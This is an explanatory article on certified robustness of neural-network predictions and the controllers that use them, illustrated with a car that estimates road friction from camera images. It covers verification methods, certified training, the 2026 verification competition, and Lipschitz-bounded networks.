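# Certified robustness of neural-network predictions, and of the controllers that act on them

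## A car that reads the road from a camera, and what a guarantee about it would say

A neural network that classifies images well can still change its answer when someone alters the image by an amount too small to see. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that the network's prediction will stay within a stated set however an attacker alters the input, as long as the alteration is no larger than a stated size. The proof covers only the prediction, but many networks feed a controller, the software that turns measurements into commands for a machine. In those systems, the prediction matters only because it affects what the machine does.

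In *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) aim to extend the proof all the way from the camera's pixels to the vehicle's motion, and they present their method as the first to do so. Their example is a car that uses its camera to estimate how slippery the road is and adjusts its steering and speed to match.

### From the image to the speed

A network labels a single camera frame with a type of weather or road surface, and a lookup table converts the label into a range of cornering stiffness (C). For small slip angles, the sideways force a tyre produces is C times the slip angle, which is the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels. At 0.02 radians, a little over one degree, a tyre produces 2,000 newtons of sideways force if C is 100,000 newtons per radian, but only 600 newtons on a road where C is 30,000.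 The controller uses the range to calculate its steering gains (how strongly it steers back for a given deviation) and a maximum safe speed.

Yang and colleagues use these ranges:

| Label | Cornering stiffness (newtons per radian) |
|---|---|
| Sunny | 80,000–120,000 |
| Light rain | 60,000–80,000 |
| Heavy rain | 40,000–60,000 |
| Snow | 20,000–40,000 |
| Asphalt | 40,000–60,000 |
| Cobblestone | 40,000–60,000 |
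| Sand | 30,000–45,000 |

The weather rows assume asphalt and the surface rows assume a dry road, so dry asphalt appears twice, with ranges that do not overlap. It is safer to treat the numbers as settings for an experiment than as tyre measurements.

The car can use either a classifier, which picks from a fixed list of labels, or a regressor, which returns a number and so can estimate the stiffness directly. *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (2023) describes a similar regressor for winter roads, which estimates a "grip factor" between 0.09 and 0.82 from ordinary windshield camera images. It also outputs an interval around each estimate, but the interval expresses the natural inaccuracy of judging friction visually and does not bound how far an attacker could shift the estimate.

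If the road is snowy and an attacker alters the frame so that the network returns "sunny", the controller receives a range of 80,000–120,000 instead of 20,000–40,000. The sideways force that a car needs in a bend grows with the square of its speed, and the force available at a given slip angle is proportional to C. By a rough calculation from the midpoints of the two ranges, the car therefore overestimates the speed it can hold by a factor of √(100,000/30,000), or about 1.8. The actual controller chooses its speed by a more careful calculation, but the error is in the same direction. A car that could take the bend at 10 metres per second would enter it at 18, and its tyres would need more than three times the expected slip angle to hold the line, if they could hold it at all.

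Yang and colleagues call this a stability attack. The attacker searches for the alteration that pushes the predicted stiffness as high as possible. In what they call an efficiency attack, the attacker seeks the lowest possible prediction, so the car treats a sunny road as snowy and crawls. Overestimates and underestimates also have unequal consequences when there is no attacker. In *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that also estimates friction from images of the road surface. They note that too high an estimate leads to excessive slip or instability, while too low an estimate only increases lap time.

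### Measuring the alteration

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ added to the original input x to alter the output. Most papers measure the size of δ with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

Suppose an image has four grey pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. If an attacker brightens only one pixel by 12, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the change are both 12. If the attacker brightens all four by 6, the ℓ2 norm is still √(4 × 36) = 12, but the ℓ∞ norm is 6. A limit on the ℓ2 norm therefore lets the attacker trade a few large changes for many small ones, while a limit on the ℓ∞ norm caps the change to each pixel separately.

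The gap between the norms widens on real images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The most common ℓ∞ limit, 8/255, lets the attacker change every pixel by 8 steps. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is an ℓ2 norm of about 12. Guarantees for the two norms therefore can't be compared by their numbers alone.

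The perturbation budget ε is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker is allowed, measured in a stated norm. A certificate at an input x guarantees that, for every perturbation δ with norm at most ε, the prediction at x + δ lies in a set S. For a classifier, S is usually a single label, and for a regressor it is an interval. The certified radius at x is the largest ε for which the proof succeeds.

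For a linear classifier, the proof takes one line. Suppose the input is two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and the classifier returns "snow" whenever the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b is positive. The ℓ2 distance from a "snow" input to the line where the label flips is its score divided by √(3² + 4²) = 5. An input with a score of 10 therefore has a certified radius of 2. An attacker needs a perturbation at least that long, such as (−1.2, −1.6), to bring the score down to zero. Deep networks have no such formula, and most of the technical work on certificates consists of finding usable substitutes.

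### Why not just attack it and see?

The alternative to proof is to test the network by running an attack on a set of images and counting how many predictions survive. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how the network's error changes with each pixel, takes a small step that increases the error, trims the total perturbation back to the budget, and repeats. The count measures how well the network withstands that particular attack, and a better attack can lower it for the same network.

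A recent case shows how far measured accuracy can drop under stronger attacks. A defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" combines a network's internal signals at several noisy image resolutions, and it had done well against AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on 100 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under plain PGD with 500 steps. They then strengthened the attack using known techniques. The defence's voting step misled the attack's gradients, so they computed the perturbations on a copy that used a simple average instead, then applied them to the original defence, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradients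 over the defence's random noise lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps and a different error function lowered it to 11.3%.

That evaluation had its own accident. In the first version of the paper the attack ran in rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 from the output of the round before. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that after 20 rounds the perturbation could reach 160/255, which wrecks the picture for a human viewer too. Fort is a co-author of the defence and so had a stake in the matter, but Zhang and colleagues accepted the correction, and the figures above come from the repaired attack. The budget always runs from the original image. (Fort also reports that a larger version of the defence kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder collection, under a properly bounded attack.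 He calls that figure preliminary.)

A successful attack proves that a network is fragile at an input, but a failed one is little evidence that it is robust. Attacks can therefore overestimate robustness, while certificates can underestimate it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may resist every perturbation within the budget without there being a workable way to prove it, and a linear classifier is trivial to certify but may be robust only within tiny radii. The share of inputs on which a network is both correct and robust thus lies between the share that certificates can prove and the share that withstands the best known attack, and these two figures can be far apart.

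### Stable, but is it right?

Suppose the network classifies an unaltered picture of a snowy road as "sunny". A certificate of radius 1 around that picture may still be valid, and it would then prove that the network returns "sunny" under every perturbation up to that size. Brau and colleagues note that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, and that the system would need access to the true answer while it runs to certify that the prediction is correct.

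Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position*, arguing that talk of "guarantees" may lull users into dropping other precautions. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It doesn't show whether an attacker has already altered the input, so an altered image can have a certificate too.

The objection is right, but it has a limit that matters for the car, which only ever receives the altered image. If an attacker flipped the label by moving the image a distance d, then the clean image is at distance d from the received one and has a different label, so no valid certificate around the received image can reach as far as d. A certificate at least as large as the attacker's budget therefore rules out a flip. Cullen and colleagues grant that the label holds against an attacker known to respect the bound. The remaining risks are an attacker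 who exceeds the budget that the designer assumed and a network that was wrong before anyone interfered.

Researchers rarely report certificates alone, because a network can certify a wrong prediction. They usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Suppose a network is tested on five snowy pictures. It labels four of them "snow", with certified radii of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4, and labels the fifth "sunny", with a radius of 2.0. Certified accuracy is 80% at radius 0, 60% at radius 0.5 and 20% at radius 1.0. The fifth picture never counts because its label is wrong. A classifier that returns "sunny" for every image has an unlimited certified radius on each one, but on a test set split evenly among the four kinds of weather, its certified accuracy is 25% at every radius.

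Accuracy falls as the certified radius grows. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0 in 2019, choosing the best network for each radius. The network they chose for the larger radius also classified fewer clean images correctly, 44% compared with 67%.

### What the car needs from the prediction

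A car that steers by camera is a closed loop, because the controller's actions change what the sensors read next. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes a simple version on small laboratory vehicles. Thirty times a second, a camera delivers a frame, a network predicts the point on the road to aim for, and a simple controller turns that point into steering and speed. The car then moves, so the next frame shows the road from a slightly different place. An error in one frame may shrink or grow over the following frames.

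Describing the car's behaviour requires its state, the few numbers that describe where it is relative to where it should be. Yang and colleagues use the sideways distance from the lane centre, the error in heading, and how fast each is changing. The car is stable if it stays close to the lane centre whenever it starts close to it.

No controller can guarantee this for every conceivable road, so its designer fixes an uncertainty set, the set of parameter values for which the controller has to work. Here the set is a range of cornering stiffness. A controller is robust if its stated guarantee holds for every value in its uncertainty set. The guarantee depends on the true stiffness lying in the set. Widening the set makes this more likely, but the controller then has to allow for the worst road in it, so the car slows down and, in the extreme, stops.

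An attack that changes a network's predictions may not change how the car drives. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) reproduced published attacks that use printed patterns to hide stop signs from a car's object detector. The strongest succeeded 71.2% of the time against the detector. But in simulated drives at 25 to 35 miles per hour, with the rest of the driving software running, none of the attacks made the car pass a stop line. They worked mostly at long range, and the tracking software had already registered the sign by the time the car had to brake. But when the same researchers designed an attack around the braking distance, the rate of violations rose by around 70%. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks and defences for the AI in self-driving cars, found that 74.6% of the works it covered tested only the AI component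 rather than the whole driving system. More recently, *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) examines whether a perturbation travels through the control loop and drives the robot off its track.

A certificate that the label does not change proves the wrong thing, because this condition is often too strict and can also be too weak. An attack that turns "asphalt" into "cobblestone" violates the condition, but the two labels share one stiffness range, so the controller receives the same input as before. Turning "sunny" into "snow" makes the car slower, which Yang and colleagues accept as safe. They give each true label a safe label set, which contains the predictions that would leave the car no less cautious. For "sunny" the set contains all four kinds of weather, and for "snow" it contains only "snow". The justification is that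 a slower car is safer. It does not come from the uncertainty set, because a sunny road's stiffness of 110,000 lies well outside the range for snow.

In other cases, even a small error makes the controller's guarantee inapplicable. Suppose the true stiffness is 38,000, near the top of the range for snow, and the network returns the neighbouring label, "heavy rain". The controller then prepares for 40,000 to 60,000, and its guarantee doesn't cover the actual road, even though the true value is only 2,000 below that range. Certifying that the label won't change may not be enough either. Wu and colleagues compute friction as an average over surface types, weighted by the probability that the network gives each type. With made-up friction values of 0.2 for snow and 0.8 for dry asphalt, probabilities of 90% and 10% give an estimate of 0.26. If an attacker shifts them to 60% and 40%, "snow" is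 still the top label, but the estimate rises to 0.44. Their system uses this estimate only as a starting point and then corrects it from the car's measured motion. A controller that used it uncorrected would plan for about two thirds more grip than before, while a certificate for the label would still be valid.

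## Bounding the network's output layer by layer

A deep network consists of many small steps that are each easy to analyse, although no single formula gives its certified radius. Linear steps compute weighted sums of their inputs and add constants. Between them, most networks apply the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). A ReLU and the weighted sum that feeds it make up a neuron, and parallel neurons form a layer. Verification tools pass the whole set of allowed images through the network together, layer by layer, and at each layer they compute bounds on the neurons' values that hold for every allowed image.

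The last layer of a classifier gives every label a score, and the network returns the label with the highest score. A verifier bounds the margin, which is the original label's score minus another label's score. If the margin over every other label stays positive for all perturbations within the budget, the label can't change. A weaker guarantee is enough for the car. In light rain, the safe label set also includes "heavy rain" and "snow", so the verifier only has to prove that "light rain" always outscores "sunny", the only unsafe label of the four. For a regressor that estimates the stiffness directly, the bounds on the output are the certificate.

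### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that needs the least computation, gives each number in the network a lower and an upper limit. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states the rule for a linear step in terms of the interval's centre μ and radius r. With weights W and constants b, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with each weight replaced by its absolute value. The weights' signs don't affect the radius because the attacker can move each input in whichever direction does the most damage.

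Suppose the earlier classifier, with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, gives an input a score of 10. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5, the radius of the score is 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.5. The score stays between 6.5 and 13.5, so the label cannot change. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the method applies it to both ends of the interval, and [−2, 5] becomes [0, 5]. A full pass takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

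The weakness of intervals already shows in a network with one input and two neurons, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1. This network computes the absolute value of x, so y really lies between 0 and 1. The interval calculation goes as follows:

- x and −x both range over [−1, 1].
- ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both range over [0, 1].
- Their sum ranges over [0, 2].

For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Intervals record each neuron's range, but not that both neurons depend on the same x. In a deep network, each layer adds slack to the bounds from the layer before, and the bounds on the final margins are often too loose to prove anything.

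### Straight lines above and below each ReLU

Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared input. Its best-known form is CROWN, a method from 2018. Suppose the number z entering a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u is negative, it always returns zero, so in both cases it behaves as a linear step. The difficult neurons are the unstable ones, where l is negative and u is positive. For these, the method replaces the bent curve with two straight lines:

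- Above: ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the line that joins the two ends of the curve.
- Below: ReLU(z) ≥ sz, for any slope s between 0 and 1.

In the two-neuron network, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons. The upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When they are added, x cancels and the sum is 1, the true maximum of y. The lower lines are sx and −tx, which add up to (s − t)x. With equal slopes this is 0, the true minimum, so the method gives the exact range of y, [0, 1]. But with slopes of 1 and 0, the lower bound would be x, which falls to −1. Because the bound depends on the slopes, newer versions of the method adjust them by gradient ascent until the bound stops improving.

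With many layers, the calculation runs backwards from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound on the margin, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. This gives a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier, and it repeats the replacement until it reaches the pixels. The limits l and u that it needs along the way come from applying the same procedure to earlier layers, or from intervals when speed matters more.

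This leaves a linear function of the image, a·x + c, that is never larger than the true margin. Its smallest value under an ℓ∞ budget ε is its value at the clean image minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. Under an ℓ2 budget, the amount subtracted is ε times the Euclidean length of a, as for the linear classifier. Cullen and colleagues note that intervals apply to more kinds of network, but linear relaxation usually gives tighter bounds.

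### Splitting the problem when the bounds are too loose

Lines are not always exact. Add two neurons to the example, so that

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2ReLU(x − ½) − 2ReLU(−x − ½).

Between x = −1 and x = 1, the graph of y is shaped like an M. It is 0 when x is −1, 0 or 1, and it peaks at ½ when x is −½ or ½. Suppose we want to prove that y stays below 0.75, which is true. The first two terms contribute an upper bound of 1, as before, and no choice of slopes for the other two brings the total below 1, so the method cannot prove the property.

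We can split the range of x at zero. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron returns x and the second and fourth return zero, so y = x − 2ReLU(x − ½), with a single unstable neuron. Bounding that neuron from below with a line of slope ½, ReLU(x − ½) ≥ ½(x − ½), gives y ≤ x − (x − ½) = ½. The other half is a mirror image with the same bound, so y never exceeds ½ and the property holds.

Branch and bound automates this. The tool computes bounds and, if they are inconclusive, splits the problem in two and tries each part again. It discards a part once the bounds prove the property there, and stops if it finds a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. Tools can split the range of an input or the state of a neuron, with one branch for z above zero and one for z below. Splitting inputs helps little with images, because an image has thousands of pixels and halving the range of one barely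 tightens the bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, PyRAT, that splits inputs when the network is small and neurons when it is large.

A complete verifier computes the smallest margin exactly (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*), usually by branch and bound. Given unlimited time, it always reaches an answer. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the margin, so it returns either "proved" or "unknown". An "unknown" result can mean that the network is fragile or just that the bound is loose.

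The obstacle is time, since each unstable neuron can double the number of parts, and 20 of them can produce about a million. Nobody knows a way around this in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network can violate even a simple property, because small ReLU networks can express logic puzzles. In the puzzle 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, for example "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes a network input, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Then ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds. Inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network includes a term x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes all these terms zero exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier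 that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no program can do.

The result concerns the worst case, so tools may still perform well on particular networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 networks that encoded random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

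### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images. De Palma notes that verifiers fail to certify the resulting networks in a reasonable time. Certified training instead uses the bounds during training.

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an image. Training for robustness would ideally lower the worst loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause, but computing it is as hard as complete verification. Adversarial training instead uses the loss on one attacked image, which may be lower than the worst loss because a stronger attack may exist. Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst loss, computed from the lower bounds on the margins. Lowering this upper bound produces weights for which the margin bounds are tight.

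Plain intervals have worked best for training, even though they are the loosest bounds. De Palma attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity. Training on intervals alone lowers accuracy a lot, however, so the leading methods combine the interval loss with the loss on attacked images. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two. If an image has an attacked loss of 0.4 and an interval loss of 2.0, and the interval loss gets a weight of 10%, the network trains on a loss of 0.56. SABR computes intervals for a small box around an attacked image rather than for the full perturbation budget.

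The price is still high. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained with MTL-IBP, for which they give these figures:

| Test images and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The network certified at 8/255 misclassifies more than 40% of clean CIFAR-10 images, whereas ordinary training gives accuracy well above 90%.

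Part of the shortfall in certified accuracy comes from the verifier. A wider version of the network in the first row has a higher clean accuracy, 85.4%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. If every unfinished case were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%, so it is unclear from these figures which network is more robust.

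Published figures also tend to overstate how well the methods perform. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings based on results on the test images. When they chose the settings on separate images instead, the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy was worse for every method they tried. They also tuned older and newer methods equally thoroughly. At small budgets the newer ones did better, with SABR stronger on clean accuracy and MTL-IBP on certified accuracy. At 8/255 all the methods performed similarly, including plain interval training, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled.

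De Palma tries to recover some of the lost accuracy with a teacher. He first trains a network adversarially, then trains a second one with certified training while also pulling its internal signals towards those of the first. The second network ends up far easier to certify than its teacher, and it has a better trade-off than certified training alone achieves. (Other researchers design networks whose output can't change quickly in the first place, which avoids bounding them layer by layer.)

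### What the tools can verify in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, is the best guide to what is practical. Thirteen tools entered in July 2026, up from seven in the 2025 ranking. The organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or producing a valid counterexample.

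A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The penalty is large enough to change the ranking. On a set of 1,080 sentence-classification tasks, the tool NeuralSAT got 963 right but had 86 answers rejected, which left it with −3,270 points and a rescaled score of zero.

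α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, as it had come first in 2025. It combines linear relaxation, with slopes it optimises for each problem, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck was second with 2,278.6, ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, and it had no wrong answers in the main part of the competition.

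The benchmarks include image classifiers and much smaller networks from control engineering:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| cersyve (safety of control systems) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
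| VGGNet16 (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties, found counterexamples to 33 and left 40 undecided after 100 seconds each. The 80% it resolved is not a certified accuracy, because the benchmark excludes every image that plain CROWN could certify. That exclusion makes the benchmark a good test of what branch and bound adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, also found 33 counterexamples but proved none of the properties.

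The largest control network has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the CIFAR-100 networks, and all the control networks have so few inputs that a tool can split the input ranges directly. Halving each of six ranges gives 64 boxes, while halving each of a CIFAR-100 image's 3,072 ranges gives a number of boxes with more than 900 digits. But the control properties are more demanding in that a cersyve property has to hold in every state the system might be in, whereas an image property covers only a small neighbourhood of one picture. In LSNC-ReLU, a tool has to determine whether a controller keeps a drone stable throughout a region of states, using a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that has to keep falling. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 LSNC-ReLU tasks. The next best tool, NNV, solved 11%, all by finding counterexamples, on a network with 275 parameters.

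A large network doesn't always make a problem hard, either. Some VGGNet16 tasks let the attacker change only one pixel, and others all of them, so solving 18 tasks doesn't show that tools can certify a classifier of that size against ordinary ℓ∞ attacks. The benchmark closest to the car's camera has 45 tasks on networks that recognise German traffic signs, with weights restricted to 1 and −1 to save computation. No tool proved robustness in any of these tasks, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36.

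### When rounding breaks the proof

All these proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number, the usual format for neural networks, holds about seven significant digits. In that format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but gives 1 if the computer subtracts first. Different processors add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can return slightly different scores for the same image.

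The car's computer rounds its calculations, so it may calculate a negative margin even when a proof shows that the margin stays above 0.0000001. The verifier rounds too, so its bounds can also be slightly wrong. Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit these errors to find images that change a network's label within a budget for which a complete verifier had declared the network robust. Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable because they certify a property however thin the margin is, while looser methods tend not to certify properties with such thin margins. One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding can only loosen the bounds. PyRAT offers bounds that account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A designer can also require a margin larger than any plausible rounding error, but has to work out how large that error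 can be on the car's hardware.

Rounding also complicates the competition, because the organisers have to decide which counterexamples are real. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that fell outside the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.0001 per pixel and the property allows each pixel to change by 2/255, or about 0.0078, the attacker can change each pixel by about 1% more than the property allows. Two tools can then give opposite answers without either being wrong, because one proves the property within the stated limits and the other finds a counterexample that works only in the extra 1%.

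In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. They run each counterexample through a fixed version of the same software and count it as fully correct only if both the input and the output meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise tools that claim a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so the rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible but doesn't guarantee that they hold for the network in exact arithmetic.

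The competition checks counterexamples, but it accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 tasks for small vision transformers (a newer type of image network), a tool called ACT reported proofs for every task and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's results may be correct, but the team that proposed the benchmark had removed images on which attacks succeeded, and warns that the remaining tasks may not reveal faulty verifiers. Another benchmark catches some false proofs by including planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding. The organisers eventually want every tool to output proofs that a separate program can check.

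## Networks with a known limit on their sensitivity

A verifier can run for 100 seconds on one image without reaching an answer, while a car's camera may deliver thirty frames a second. Some researchers avoid running a verifier by building networks whose outputs can change only slowly as the input changes. They can then certify a prediction from the scores the network already computes.

The limit on the rate of change is the Lipschitz constant L, named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

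‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

If a network has a Lipschitz constant of L = 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, wherever the input started. Norms are ℓ2 unless stated otherwise.

### From a margin to a radius

For a classifier, f(x) is the list of scores, one for each label. Suppose "snow" leads with 1.0 and "heavy rain" follows with 0.5, a margin of 0.5. An attacker who lowers only the first score has to move it by 0.5. It is cheaper to lower "snow" by 0.25 and raise "heavy rain" by 0.25, because the length of that change is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. In general, the shortest change that closes a margin m has length m/√2. A perturbation of size ε moves the scores by at most Lε, so the label can't change while Lε is below m/√2. This gives

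certified radius = m / (√2 L).

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.35. (If L limits the ℓ∞ norm of both the perturbation and the scores, each score can move by Lε and the divisor is 2L.)

Allowing any label in the safe set makes the certified radius larger. Suppose the true label is "light rain" and the scores are 1.0 for "light rain", 0.9 for "heavy rain" and 0.3 for "sunny". The prediction is guaranteed to stay "light rain" only up to a radius of 0.1/√2, or 0.07. But "sunny" is the only unsafe label, and its score is 0.7 below the top score, so the car is safe up to a radius of 0.7/√2, or 0.49.

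A regressor has a single output, which moves by at most Lε. If L is 20,000 newtons per radian for each unit of ℓ2 distance and the budget ε is 0.35, an attacker can shift the stiffness estimate by at most 7,000 newtons per radian. An accurate network can't have an arbitrarily small L. If two images lie 50 apart and show roads with stiffnesses of 30,000 and 100,000, a network that gets both right must have an L of at least 1,400.

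This bound concerns the shift in the estimate and not its distance from the truth. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, bound the distance from the truth too, for a network that estimates a camera's position and angle relative to a flat sign. They know the sign's shape, so they can calculate the image that the camera would see from any pose. They test the network on a grid of poses and use Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps:

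error ≤ (η + δ)(L₁L₂ + 1) + e.

Here η is the grid size, δ is the largest distance between poses that produce the same image, and e is the worst error on the grid. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. With η + δ = 0.02, L₁L₂ = 4 and e = 0.05, the error is at most 0.15 for every pose in the region. The guarantee requires a fully visible sign and a black-and-white image with limited pixel noise. No comparable formula gives the image of a road from its friction, so the error of a friction estimator on clean images must be assumed.

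### Why an ordinary network's bound is useless

Most standard networks have a Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after training, and computing it exactly is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers takes much less computation and gives an upper bound. A weight matrix stretches distances by at most its spectral norm (its largest singular value), and a ReLU never increases a distance, so the product of the spectral norms bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

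The product of the layers' spectral norms is usually far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose a layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and ½, and the next multiplies them by ½ and 2. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But ignoring the ReLUs, the two layers together return the inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For ten successive pairs, the product is about a million. A margin of 10 then gives a certified radius of 0.000007, while the true constant would give 7.

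Ordinary networks really are sensitive, so a sharper estimate of L would not give them useful certificates. Brau and colleagues measured the margin of a ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, while moving from one CIFAR-10 picture towards the nearest change of label. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A margin can fall at a rate of at most √2 L, so this network's L must be above 100. At the same picture, a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

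### Layers that preserve distances

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm makes every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its constant is at most 1, so the product of the constants is also at most 1. But this doesn't solve the problem, because the margins can shrink along with L. In the example, the layers would multiply their inputs by 1 and ¼ and then by ¼ and 1, so each pair would shrink everything to a quarter, and ten pairs would leave about a millionth of the signal.

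Orthogonal matrices avoid this. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, and multiplying a vector by W then preserves its length, as a rotation does. Keeping W orthogonal is difficult because training changes the weights. A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity keeps W close to orthogonal, but gives no exact limit on its sensitivity. Other methods train free parameters and convert them into weights with a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, the free parameter could be an angle, which the formula converts into the matrix that rotates vectors by that angle.

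The steps between the weight matrices can also shrink distances. A ReLU, for example, turns both −1 and −3 into 0. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within small groups, so that (1, 3) becomes (3, 1). Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so the vector's length stays the same. Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its rate of change has no upper limit. Researchers have built modified versions with a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

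If a 1-Lipschitz network has tiny margins, its certified radii are valid but too small to be useful, so training also has to enlarge the margins. One common loss is max(0, √2 Lε − m), where m is the margin and ε is the radius the designer wants. For a radius of 0.5 and L = 1, each image needs a margin of 0.71. An image with a margin of 0.5 adds 0.21 to the loss, and one with a margin of 0.9 adds nothing. In an ordinary network, training could lower this loss by doubling all the scores, but that would also double the network's true L and gain no robustness. With L fixed at 1, the loss falls only if training moves the decision boundaries away from the images.

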